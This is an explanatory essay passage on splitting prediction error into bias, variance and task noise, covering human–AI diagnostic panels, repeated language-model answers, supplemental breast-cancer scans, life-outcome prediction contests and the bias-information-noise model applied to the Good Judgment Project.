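An AI model makes a good panel member if its mistakes differ from those of the people on the panel. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, with 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians and lists from five language models. Each diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy, which they estimated on a separate part of the cases.

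Four of the five models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician improved the results of every model. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and in 30% to 38% of those cases an individual physician had listed it. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. The models agreed with each other more than with physicians, especially on wrong answers, so a panel of models alone had less to gain from voting.

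The platform's editors may favor instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as an upper limit on what clinics could expect. The models they tested date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The best model in the study gained least from adding physicians, so adding a human to the panel probably helps less now.

Asking one model many times gives even less diversity. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small models to questions that call for rough estimates of quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model to the same question correlated at 0.906 across questions, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones, much like Arbuzov's twelve evaluators. Averaging thirty answers reduced the error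 by a median of 1.7%. On any one question, the answers scattered independently around the model's average, but that average was usually far from the truth. When each answer is treated as a judge in the three-way split, almost all of the avoidable error is bias.

Letting the models debate for three rounds cut the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged, so their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. Mixing five different models of similar accuracy worked better, with 6.6% less error than teams of the same models working separately, but none of the 4,928 mixtures did significantly better than a team of the best single model. These tests used small models and one kind of question. Hägele and colleagues found that variance makes up more of a model's error when the model reasons for longer, so repeated answers should help more there.

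### Cheaper substitutes for a second judge

#### Asking the same person again

A second answer from the same person is easier to arrange than an answer from a second person, but it reduces only the variance between occasions. In the earlier example of three invented judges, the variance of 3.33 consisted of 2.67 from general severity, 0.17 from lasting differences in pattern and 0.5 from changes between occasions. Averaging two answers from one judge halves only the 0.5, which leaves a variance of 3.08, while averaging one answer each from two judges halves all three parts, which leaves 1.67.

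Experimental results match the arithmetic. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Vul and Pashler (2008), who found that averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, and Herzog and Hertwig (2009), who found that the gain grows if the person reconsiders the question from a different premise. In *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* (Hasan and Trueblood, 2022), undergraduates and medical professionals classified each cell image twice, as cancer or not, and stated their confidence. Keeping each person's more confident answer improved accuracy in both groups. A second answer should help most in tasks like the one with tilted cards, where about two thirds of each person's shortfall came from imprecision.

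#### Forms and guidelines

A scoring form can reduce pattern differences by fixing which aspects judges score and how much each one counts. Arbuzov suggests that unstructured job interviews predict performance poorly because each interviewer weighs the same answers differently. A shared set of weights removes that source of variance and costs far less than a second interview.

But a guideline replaces everyone's answer with one answer, so any error in it becomes bias. Take the scan with a 0.8 chance of a tumor, where half the doctors said 0.5 and half said 0.7. Their squared bias was 0.04 and their variance 0.01, for a total of 0.05. A guideline that made them all say 0.7 would reduce the total to 0.01, while one that made them all say 0.5 would raise it to 0.09, even though they would agree perfectly. On this scan, a guideline helps only if its answer is within about 0.22 (the square root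 of 0.05) of 0.8, the best achievable prediction.

#### A statistical model of the judge

The third substitute is a regression fitted to the judge's own answers. As explained in the previous section, it often predicts outcomes better than the judge does. Psychologists call this "judgmental bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the bootstrap resampling used to compute confidence intervals.

Kane and Broomell (2020), in *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition to human forecasting*, treat people's beliefs the way statisticians treat a fitted model, as the result of learning from limited and noisy data. The older lens model takes the weights a judge gives to cues as fixed, but in Kane and Broomell's account the same person would have learned different weights from a different sample of experience. They argue that this helps to explain when averaging judgments works and when models of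 judges succeed.

Modeling a judge and averaging several judges reduce different parts of the error. Suppose a loan officer distrusts bakeries after seeing three fail, and on some days forgets to check the applicant's savings. A model of this officer's decisions would always include savings but would still penalize bakeries. Averaging the officer's judgments with those of colleagues who have dealt with other bakeries reduces both errors. Averaging models of several officers would also reduce both, without anyone reading a new file, but it would keep any false lessons the officers all learned.

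Replacing a judge with a model of that judge loses whatever the judge knows that the recorded features don't show. An organization can test how much this matters on closed cases by checking whether the part of the judge's answers that the regression can't predict helps to predict the outcome. Where a new population has no known outcomes, experts may still help to supply the data. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test a method that combines a predictive model from one domain with expert judgment to generate training data for another.

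### How many opinions to buy

Going from k to k + 1 independent judges reduces the squared error by V / k − V / (k + 1), which is V / (k(k + 1)). The second opinion removes half the variance, the third a sixth and the fourth a twelfth. An organization should keep buying opinions until the next one costs more than the reduction in error is worth.

Suppose a $10,000 error on an insurance claim costs the firm $400, and the cost grows with the square of the error. If errors are measured in thousands of dollars, each unit of squared error costs $4. With a variance of 125, relying on one underwriter costs $500 per claim in variance alone.

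| Underwriters | Cost of remaining variance | Saving from the last one added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | |
| 2 | $250 | $250 |
| 3 | $167 | $83 |
| 4 | $125 | $42 |
| 5 | $100 | $25 |

If each estimate costs $60, the firm should buy three. The squared bias of 100 costs another $400 per claim however many estimates the firm buys, so after the third, its money is better spent on reducing the bias. If the underwriters' distances from the group answer have correlation r, the saving from each added estimate is multiplied by 1 − r.

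Votes don't follow this formula, but an organization that has run an audit can measure the gain directly by drawing panels of different sizes from its own data and scoring them, as Wolf and colleagues did. *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* reports that, among users of an online training platform, single nonexperts were right 58.6% of the time, groups of four 64.9% and groups of eight 68.5%. Single experts were right 68.4% of the time. The first three extra people added about 2 points each and the next four about 0.9 each. Eight nonexperts matched one expert, so for this task the choice depends on which costs less.

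Getting extra opinions only where they can change the result saves more readings than fine-tuning the number of judges per case. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of cases, and when they agree, a third vote can't change the majority. Using a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same 78.4% accuracy with an average of 2.42 readings per case instead of 3. The saving in mammogram screening would be much larger because most mammograms are unambiguous. Wolf and colleagues suggest a similar scheme in which two radiologists read every image and a larger panel judges only the disputed ones. Such a scheme never reviews cases where the first two readers make the same mistake.

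## When task noise is largest: better information

Task noise depends on the information the judges had, so the outcome may still be knowable even when task noise is large. In the newspaper quiz, task noise lowered readers' accuracy by 24.8 points, yet anyone who looked up the precinct's results would have made no mistakes. The remedy is a new source that contains information the old one doesn't.

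Suppose a clinic sees 200 patients, 100 of whom have a tumor. The scan looks suspicious for 80 of the patients with tumors and 20 of those without. The best achievable prediction is a 0.8 chance of a tumor after a suspicious scan and 0.2 after a clean one, so the task noise under squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The clinic now adds an equally reliable blood test whose errors are independent of the scan's.

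| Scan | Blood test | Patients with a tumor | Patients without | Chance of a tumor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Suspicious | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Suspicious | Clean | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Clean | Suspicious | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Clean | Clean | 4 | 64 | 6% |

Task noise is 0.055 for the 136 patients whose results agree and 0.25 for the 64 whose results conflict. The average across all 200 patients is 0.118, about a quarter less than before.

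Suppose the clinic had instead bought software that measures the shadow on the scan. Used alone, the software is right 80% of the time, the same as the blood test. But it flags exactly the patients whose scans already looked suspicious, so their chance of a tumor is still 0.8 and task noise is still 0.16. A new cue helps only if it separates tumors from harmless cases among patients who looked alike without it.

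When all mistakes count equally, adding the blood test to the scan doesn't help. The best answers produce 40 mistakes in 200 patients with or without it, because a tumor is as likely as not when the two results conflict. The blood test helps when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If a missed tumor is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic with only the scan should order a biopsy for everyone, since a patient with a clean scan still has a 20% chance of a tumor. That leads to 100 unnecessary biopsies. A clinic with both results can skip the 68 patients who had two clean ones. It will then miss 4 tumors, which count as 36 false alarms, and order 36 unnecessary biopsies, for a total of 72 instead of 100.

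### Testing a source before the judges see it

A hospital can estimate what a new source of information is worth before any doctor uses it. It first lists possible sources, such as a blood test, an older scan for comparison or a few questions for the patient. Doctors can suggest some, but their suggestions need checking because people can misjudge what is informative. Some quiz readers told journalists that they took American flags as a sign of Trump support, but Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues note that neighborhoods with prominent flags were evenly split between the candidates.

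The hospital then collects the candidate source for a sample of cases, waits for the outcomes, and fits the benchmark with and without that source. The difference between the two errors on held-out cases is the estimated reduction in task noise. The sample should be random, because if doctors order the blood test only for patients who already worry them, the comparison won't show what the test adds for other patients. It's also safer to test one or two sources at a time, because a benchmark with more inputs needs more cases to learn from. If the benchmark can't make use of a good source, the comparison will understate the source's value, just as a weak benchmark overstates task noise.

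The gain also has to exceed the cost. Suppose the insurer from the last section, for which each unit of squared error costs $4, has claims with an average task noise of 100. A fifth of them are complicated, with a task noise of 300, and the rest are simple, with a task noise of 50. An inspector's visit costs $150 and halves the task noise, so it saves $600 on a complicated claim and $100 on a simple one. Inspecting every claim saves $200 per claim on average, a net gain of $50. Inspecting only the complicated claims raises the net gain to $90, averaged over all claims.

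### Extra scans for women with dense breasts

Medical imaging has some of the best evidence on new sources of information, because a second kind of scan can show what the first can't. Dense breast tissue and small tumors both look white on a mammogram, according to the University of Cambridge's account of BRAID, a British trial. Even the most skilled reader may therefore be unable to see a tumor in dense tissue.

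*Comparison of supplemental breast cancer imaging techniques* (Gilbert, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial's interim results. The researchers recruited 9,361 women aged 50 to 70 at ten screening sites, all with dense breasts and a mammogram that showed no cancer. They randomly allocated the women, in batches by day or by screening van, to one of three extra scans or to no extra scan. Abbreviated MRI is a shortened MRI scan, and contrast-enhanced mammography is a mammogram taken after an injection that makes blood vessels easier to see. The call-back and biopsy rates come from AuntMinnie's *BRAID study shows promise for imaging dense breasts*.

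| | Women allocated | Women scanned | Cancers found per 1,000 scans (95% interval) | Called back | Biopsied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbreviated MRI | 2,318 | 2,130 | 17.4 (12.2 to 23.9) | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography | 2,235 | 2,035 | 19.2 (13.7 to 26.1) | 9.7% | 4.4% |
| Automated ultrasound | 2,240 | 2,141 | 4.2 (1.9 to 8.0) | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| No extra scan | 2,568 | | | | |

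According to the University of Cambridge, ordinary mammograms find about 8 cancers per 1,000 women with dense breasts. That is less than a third of the number that mammograms and MRI found together. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and those that MRI and contrast-enhanced mammography found were half the size of those that ultrasound found.

Most of the women called back did not have cancer. Per 1,000 women, MRI found 17 cancers and caused about 80 false alarms, contrast-enhanced mammography found 19 and caused about 78, and ultrasound found 4 and caused about 36. Ultrasound called back fewer women but caused about twice as many false alarms for each cancer it found. If a missed cancer again counts as nine false alarms, the net gain per 1,000 women is 9 × 17 − 80 = 73 for MRI, 93 for contrast-enhanced mammography and zero for ultrasound. These figures leave out the price of the scans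 and their side effects. In the contrast-enhanced mammography group, 24 women reacted to the injection, one of them severely.

The value of a source also depends on how its readers respond to it. *Patient acceptance and implementation of automated breast ultrasound* reports that in the SomoInsight study, adding ultrasound to mammography found 1.9 more cancers per 1,000 women but raised the call-back rate from 15.0% to 28.5%. That is about 70 extra false alarms per extra cancer, compared with 8 or 9 in BRAID. A hospital therefore can't safely rely on another hospital's estimate of a new scan's value.

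BRAID doesn't show how much of the hidden disease was task noise. The radiologists who cleared the mammograms were ordinary readers, and a better one might have spotted some of these cancers. Gilbert and colleagues note that the trial doesn't estimate overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. It also doesn't show that extra scans save lives. The University of Cambridge reached its figure of up to 700 lives saved a year by assuming that screening reduces mortality for about 20% of the cancers it detects.

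The detection rates also come from the first round of extra scans, which finds tumors that have built up over years. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial of full MRI for women with extremely dense breasts, MRI found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in the first round and 5.8 in the next, according to *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*. Unlike BRAID so far, DENSE showed that offering MRI halved the rate of interval cancers, from 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 women invited. So at least some of the cancers MRI found would otherwise have surfaced soon afterwards.

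### Choosing who gets the extra scan

Few screening programs could offer MRI to everyone. DenseBreast-info's *Can Faster Supplemental Screening Reduce Missed Breast Cancers* (2026) lists cost, limited scanner capacity and long scan times as obstacles. In DENSE, only 59% of the women invited accepted. As with the insurer's inspections, it makes sense to collect the extra information only where it is likely to matter.

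A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to pick those women. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the software scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with normal results and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) at high risk of a hidden cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,315 of these women to either an offer of MRI or ordinary screening. Over 27 months, they counted late detections, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumors larger than 15 millimeters and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. The rate was 26 per 1,000 without MRI and 5 per 1,000 with it. Among women the software rated as low risk, who were not part of the randomized comparison, the rate was just under 3 per 1,000.

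If these rates held for everyone, scanning all 4,555 high-risk women would prevent about 97 late detections, or one for every 47 scans. Scanning the other 55,255 could prevent at most about 165, or roughly one for every 330 scans. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the interval cancer rate also fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 4.1 in DENSE, which selected women by breast density alone.

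The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the rates imply only about 20 late detections in the whole trial. Gudmundsson adds that the software's effect on deaths and its cost-effectiveness are still unknown, and that it is a research tool not approved for clinical use.

The software used the same mammograms that the radiologists had cleared, so those images contained evidence of risk that a reading of "normal" did not capture. A hospital that blamed every hidden cancer on the limits of mammography would therefore overstate its task noise. It might get part of the benefit of a new scanner by reading its existing images better.

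### Predicting how lives turn out

Radiologists know which scan to try next, but people who predict how someone's life will go often have no obvious next source of information, even when they start with a great deal of it.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, hundreds of researchers used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades at age 15. They had up to 12,942 pieces of information on each child from birth to age 9, such as family income and teachers' reports, and could train their models on 2,121 children. The best prediction of grades had an R² of 0.19 on new cases, so its squared error was only 19% lower than that of predicting the average grade for every child.

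In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated why life outcomes are hard to predict. They divided squared error into irreducible error, which is the same as task noise, and learning error, which is the gap between a model's prediction and the true average for people with the same recorded information. A better model or more training cases can reduce learning error. They then interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or much worse than the best model predicted. The main interviewer in each case didn't know the child's predicted or actual grades.

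The interviews turned up three sources of irreducible error:

- Some events happened after the data ended. Charles, whose predicted grade average was 3.15 out of 4, got 1.75 in a semester when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there.
- Some facts existed but nobody recorded them. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents gave her stability.
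- Some answers were too coarse. Hennessey said at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. The two fought physically, and her mother sometimes called the police. Her average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

Each of these would need a different fix, such as predicting closer to the outcome, asking another question or offering more answer options. But the interviews didn't reveal a short list of questions that would have helped with most children. A wealthy family from another state mentored one boy, and another boy's landlord built him a gym in the basement. A survey could include questions about both and still miss whatever mattered for the next child.

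Longer surveys also make learning harder. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that a simple model using 1,000 pieces of information, singly and in pairs, has 500,500 weights to estimate, far more than data on 2,121 children can support. A new question can therefore reduce task noise without improving predictions. The researchers don't estimate how much error comes from task noise and how much from learning with too little data, so nobody knows how the remaining 81% divides between the two.

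A later contest shows that one good question can be more useful than a huge database. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One dataset was a survey of 1,382 people. The other, used by a smaller group of teams, was the government's records on about 6 million. The contest scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the people who had a child and is usually right about the people it picks.

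| Information used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Survey: age, sex, partner, education and existing children | 0.25 |
| Survey: only whether and when people intended to have a child | 0.64 |
| Survey: the best model with everything | 0.76 |
| Government records: the best model | 0.59 |

The last two rows aren't directly comparable, because a larger share of the people in the survey had a child. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the records model still had the larger squared error. The records don't include people's intentions. When the researchers removed intentions from the survey data, the survey models also got much worse, so the other survey answers couldn't make up for the loss.

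More cases would not have helped much, since the gains became small beyond roughly 1,000 people for the survey and 100,000 for the records. Combining the best models didn't improve the results either, and on the records all five top models missed the same 21% of people who had a child. This pattern fits large task noise, though models that all had the same weakness would produce it too.

Sivak and colleagues also used a simulation to estimate the highest score any prediction could reach. Simulated people's outcomes depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, which covered how quickly couples conceive, whether pregnancies survive and whether contraception fails. A model given everything except the chance events reached an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births come from contraceptive failure. The true ceiling could be higher, because the simulation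 counts differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, and medical tests might reveal some of them. It could also be lower if other chance events matter, such as a couple splitting up.

### When more information makes judges worse

Information that lowers task noise can still raise total error if judges use it poorly. In the used-car study described earlier, adding a third cue barely improved the best regression, but people's estimates became much less consistent and seemed to become less accurate. In the study of reoffending by Lin and colleagues, people also fell further behind the algorithms when case descriptions were longer.

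Judges may also count repeated information twice, as they can with a model's advice. A doctor at the clinic who mistook the shadow-measuring software for a second independent test would put the chance of a tumor at 94% after two alerts, when it is 80%. The expected squared error would rise from 0.16 to 0.18.

A hospital should test a new source of information on the benchmark first, and then on a few doctors. The doctors should read some cases with it and similar cases without it. If the benchmark improves and the doctors don't, the information is good but is presented to them poorly. The hospital could then replace a weaker cue with the new one, or use a formula to combine the results and show the doctors a single probability.

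### When no better source exists

If every candidate fails the test or costs too much, the judges have to accept the task noise, but they can still limit the harm it causes.

Stating probabilities is the easiest change. In ScreenTrustMRI, a woman with a 26 in 1,000 chance of late detection and one with a 3 in 1,000 chance received the same normal result, although only the first had much to gain from another scan. Giving a verdict instead of a probability also adds error. After a suspicious scan at the clinic, a doctor who says "tumor" as if it were certain has an expected squared error of 0.20, while one who says 80% has 0.16. When the information is very weak, calibrated probabilities will be nearly the same for everyone. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* describes models that predicted how long individuals would live from basic social and demographic facts. The best had an R²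 of 0.013, and most predictions fell between 76 and 82 years. An insurer could still use such predictions for the average of a large group, but they are too imprecise for planning one person's retirement.

Judges can also decline to decide some cases. With both the scan and the blood test, 32 of the clinic's 40 mistakes are among the 64 patients whose results conflict. If the doctors gave no verdict on those patients, they would be wrong about only 8 of the other 136, or 6%. This helps only if the 64 get a useful next step. Another scan in three months is often better than a guess, because it can show whether a shadow has grown. Some decisions can't be postponed, such as when a court has to sentence someone today.

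The last possibility is to make mistakes cheaper. Suppose a bank earns $1,500 on a $10,000 loan that the customer repays and loses $8,000 on one that the customer doesn't. If a group of applicants has a 20% chance of default and the bank can't tell them apart, it loses an average of $400 on each loan. The bank could start with $1,000 loans, which limit the loss and provide information that the application form lacked. At a tenth of the profit and a tenth of the loss, these cost the bank an average of $40 per applicant. If the 80% who repay then have only a 5% chance of defaulting on the full loan, the bank earns an average of $1,025 on each of them, or $780 per original applicant after the cost of the small loans.

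Lundberg and colleagues similarly advise decision makers to care less about accuracy and more about whether predictions improve outcomes. For a school, that may mean checking grades every few weeks and helping children whose grades are falling, instead of trying to identify them at age 9. Charles's mother did something like this when she became concerned about his schoolwork and banned him from the basement. By his own account, he got As in every later year.

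## Checking which part a remedy changed

An insurer sends its underwriters on a course, and their average squared error falls from 325 to 250. The total shows that the course helped but not how, and the firm's next decision depends on how. Here are two invented courses that start from the underwriters' earlier split and reach the same total by different routes:

| | Before | After course 1 | After course 2 |
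|---|---|---|---|
| Task noise | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Variance | 125 | 125 | 50 |
| Error of one underwriter | 325 | 250 | 250 |
| Error of an average of three | 242 | 167 | 217 |

With one underwriter per claim, both courses reduce the error by 75. If the firm averages three estimates, the first course still reduces the error by 75, but the second reduces it by only 25 because averaging would have removed most of that variance anyway.

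### Two groups and one set of cases

To find out which part of the error the course changed, the firm needs a comparison group. It picks half the underwriters at random to take the course. Afterward, both halves estimate the same closed claims without conferring, and the firm calculates bias, variance and task noise for each half. If underwriters volunteered instead, the better ones might sign up, and their existing skill could look like an effect of the course. If the halves got different claims, one half might get simpler ones with less task noise and appear to have improved. Testing everyone before and after the course can't replace the comparison group, because people also get better with practice.

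This check is easier than the original diagnosis because it doesn't need a benchmark. Measured bias is the group answer's error minus the benchmark's error, and the benchmark's error cancels out of the comparison when both halves judge the same claims from the same files. The change in bias is then the change in the group answer's error, and the change in variance is the change in the gap between the average underwriter's error and the group answer's error. In the table, the group answer's error falls from 200 to 125 after course 1 and stays at 200 after course 2. The two halves should be the same size, because small panels make variance look like bias.

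The shortcut fails if the remedy changes what the judges know. People who forecast wars or elections don't work from a fixed set of information, and a training course may lead them to read more news. The best achievable prediction then differs between the trained and untrained groups, and a fall in the group answer's error could come from less bias, less task noise or both.

### The bias-information-noise model

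Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built the BIN model for this situation in *Bias, Information, Noise*. In this model, a remedy can change information as well as bias and noise. The model's "noise" is not quite the same as the variance in the three-way split, so it is called BIN noise here.

In the example that introduces the parts, a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the chance of two heads. Covariance, in the last column, measures how much the forecasts and outcomes move together.

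| What the forecaster knows or believes | Forecasts | Average | Variance | Covariance with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rules | always 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| The first toss | 0 or 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| The first toss, and thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0 or 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.075 |
| The first toss, and an unrelated toss mistaken for the second | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

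The second forecaster's answers vary only as much as the evidence justifies, so their variance equals the covariance, and that amount is information. The last forecaster has the same useful information, but the variance of the answers is 0.125 higher than it justifies, and that excess is BIN noise. The noise raises the last forecaster's Brier score to 0.25, which is worse than the 0.1875 scored by someone who knows only the rules.

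The third forecaster is biased, with an average forecast of 0.30 when two heads come up 25% of the time. But the variance of these forecasts exceeds the covariance, even though nothing random was added to them. On a scale that stops at 0 and 1, bias and BIN noise get mixed together, so Satopää and colleagues define the parts on a hidden, unbounded scale.

Each event has a position on that scale, Z*, which sums up everything that pushes the event towards happening or not happening. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading, Z, which is their own version of that sum. The model assumes that both follow bell curves and sets the variance of Z* to 1. The three parts are then:

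- Bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- Information = covariance of Z and Z*, which runs from 0 (knowing nothing) to 1 (knowing the outcome)
- BIN noise = variance of Z − information

The forecaster reports the probability Φ(Z / √(1 − information)), where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. This formula is correct for someone with no bias and no BIN noise, and the model assumes that forecasters wrongly think they have neither. If they knew about their errors, they would correct for them, and an analyst could not recover bias, information and noise from the forecasts.

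In the forecasting tournament described below, the average of Z* was −0.89, and untrained forecasters had a bias of 0.46 and information of 0.34. Under the model, their median forecast is about 30%, and it would be about 14% without the bias.

The model gives each group one value for each part, so it describes groups rather than individuals. It also assumes that the questions are independent. BINtools, a free software package, estimates the parts from the outcomes and the forecasts of the control and treatment groups. In simulations with 100 questions, Satopää and colleagues recovered the true values with a typical error below 0.14, and usually well below 0.05.

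### Dividing the credit

The effect of changing one part depends on the other two, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to an improvement. The paper illustrates this with an extreme case in which events happen half the time and neither the control group nor the treatment group is biased. The control group has no information and unlimited BIN noise, so it forecasts 0 or 1 at random and has a Brier score of 0.5. The treatment group has complete information and no BIN noise, so its Brier score is 0.

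| Order of the changes | Credit to information | Credit to less BIN noise |
|---|---|---|
| Information first | 0 | 0.5 |
| BIN noise first | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.125 | 0.375 |

If the control group gets the information first, its random errors still keep the score at 0.5. Removing the BIN noise then lowers the score to 0, so the whole improvement is attributed to that step. If the BIN noise is removed first, the group always says 0.5 and scores 0.25, and adding the information then lowers the score to 0.

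No order is more correct than another, so the researchers average each part's credit over all possible orders (six, when all three parts change). The result is the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members. The credits always add up to the total improvement in the model. The method is still a convention, and no experiment could show that information deserves a quarter of the credit in this example.

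### The Good Judgment Project

The data came from a forecasting tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people in a team called the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. The researchers used yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days and worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. They estimated that such changes happened about 19% of the time. Each comparison used between 87 and 191 questions, and both groups answered the same ones.

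The project tried three ways of improving forecasts. It randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course on probability, and some to teams whose members could discuss the questions before forecasting individually. At the end of each year, it put the most accurate 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in elite teams.

These are the results for forecasts 30 days before the outcome. The percentages are reductions in the comparison group's expected Brier score.

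| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less BIN noise | Actual Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.21 to 0.19 |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 0.18 to 0.16 |
| Teams instead of individuals, untrained | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 0.22 to 0.18 |
| Teams instead of individuals, trained | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 0.19 to 0.14 |
| Superforecasters instead of trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% | 0.14 to 0.08 |

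The course warned people about overconfidence, confirmation bias and the neglect of base rates (how often similar events happen), and its designers expected any benefit to come from reducing these biases. But almost the whole gain for individuals came from a reduction in BIN noise. Their bias fell by only 0.01 on the hidden scale, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.04, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true change lies in that range if the model is right. The median forecast moved from about 30% to about 29%, still about twice what it should have been.

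Working in a team lowered trained forecasters' bias by 0.11, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.16. Superforecasters' bias was a further 0.11 below that of trained teams, but the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.35, so the 10.0% in the table is uncertain. The researchers put the probability that superforecasters were less biased at 0.73, and the probability that they had less BIN noise at almost 1. Superforecasters were also selected for their performance, so this comparison can't separate the effect of putting them together from how they already differed from other good forecasters.

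The researchers also calculated that, for untrained individuals, removing all BIN noise would cut the Brier score by 50.3%, removing all bias would cut it by 33.0%, and providing full information would cut it by 16.0%. The course achieved about an eighth of the possible gain from BIN noise and a fortieth of that from bias. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Satopää said that, as a rule of thumb, BIN noise accounts for half of the difference between regular forecasters and superforecasters, and bias and information account for a quarter each. The published percentages for this difference are closer to 50, 30 and 20.

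Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course on biases steadied people's forecasts, rather than reducing their bias, because it gave them a finer sense of probability, so they turned the same hunch into the same number more often. Starting from base rates would also make forecasts vary less. Reducing bias takes more work, because a forecaster has to find the right base rate for African dictatorships one week and for the Nikkei index the next. The researchers proposed these explanations after seeing the results, and they warn against hindsight bias. The experiments can't show which parts of the course made the forecasts steadier.

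Teams helped more with bias when the outcome was up to 60 days away and more with information near the end, when there was more news to share. About ten days before the outcome, superforecasters were briefly more biased than regular teams because their forecasts of change were too low. The researchers think the superforecasters were playing to win. Someone who believes the chance is 5% but says 0.5% does worse on average, but comes out slightly ahead 19 times out of 20. If so, neither a course nor a second opinion would fix the bias, and the tournament would have to change what it rewards.

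### What pooling methods change

The course produced an improvement its designers had not aimed for. With averaging, the variance formula predicts which part of the error should shrink. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues tested this prediction on the same tournament, using each pooled forecast as the treatment and the individual forecasts as the control.

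Taking a simple average of untrained individuals' forecasts 30 days before the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.05. Less BIN noise improved it by 0.07, but more bias and less information worsened it by 0.02.

The loss is consistent with the rule that averaging leaves bias alone, because the two accounts measure bias on different scales. Suppose two forecasters have readings of −2 and 0 on the hidden scale, which correspond to probabilities of 2% and 50%. The average of the probabilities is 26%, but the average of the readings is −1, which corresponds to 16%. Averaging probabilities pulls the answer towards 50%, because an error can push a forecast of 2% up a long way but down by only two points. In the three-way split, the group answer is the average probability, so the bias includes that pull before anyone pools forecasts, whereas in BIN the pull appears only when someone averages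 the probabilities.

A probit average, which averages the readings and converts the result back to a probability, avoids the pull. It works almost entirely by reducing BIN noise and leaves bias and information roughly unchanged.

Two other methods improved all three parts:

- In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. Markets extracted the most information and reduced the Brier score most among the methods that need no record of past accuracy. This result rests on one year of the tournament.
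- The regularized Bayesian aggregator is a statistical method that estimates how much of the disagreement must be BIN noise. It treats part of the rest as a sign that people know different things and usually pushes the average further from 50%. About half its gain came from less BIN noise.

An organization with records of past outcomes can get much of this by recalibrating the probit average. When the researchers combined recalibration with extra weight for recent forecasts and better forecasters, recalibration accounted for nearly all the reduction in bias. At long horizons it also seemed to add BIN noise, probably because the formula was fitted partly to chance patterns.

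The best method for combining forecasts depended on the forecasters. Members of a team have already shared information, so averaging has less BIN noise to remove. Their remaining disagreements also contain little private information, so the Bayesian aggregator did worse than a probit average for crowds made up almost entirely of teammates. For superforecasters, a plain average did about as well as any other method except shortly before the outcome.

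### What counts as BIN noise

These results suggest that most remedies work mainly by reducing random scatter, but BIN noise includes more than scatter between people. It is any variation in a reading that is unrelated to the outcome, and forecasters can share it, for example when a hundred of them read the same mistaken article. The three-way split counts shared mistakes, such as the quiz readers' misreading of open sky, as bias. BIN would count only the readers' overall lean toward Trump as bias and most of the rest as noise, even though averaging 1,600 guesses per image did not reduce it.

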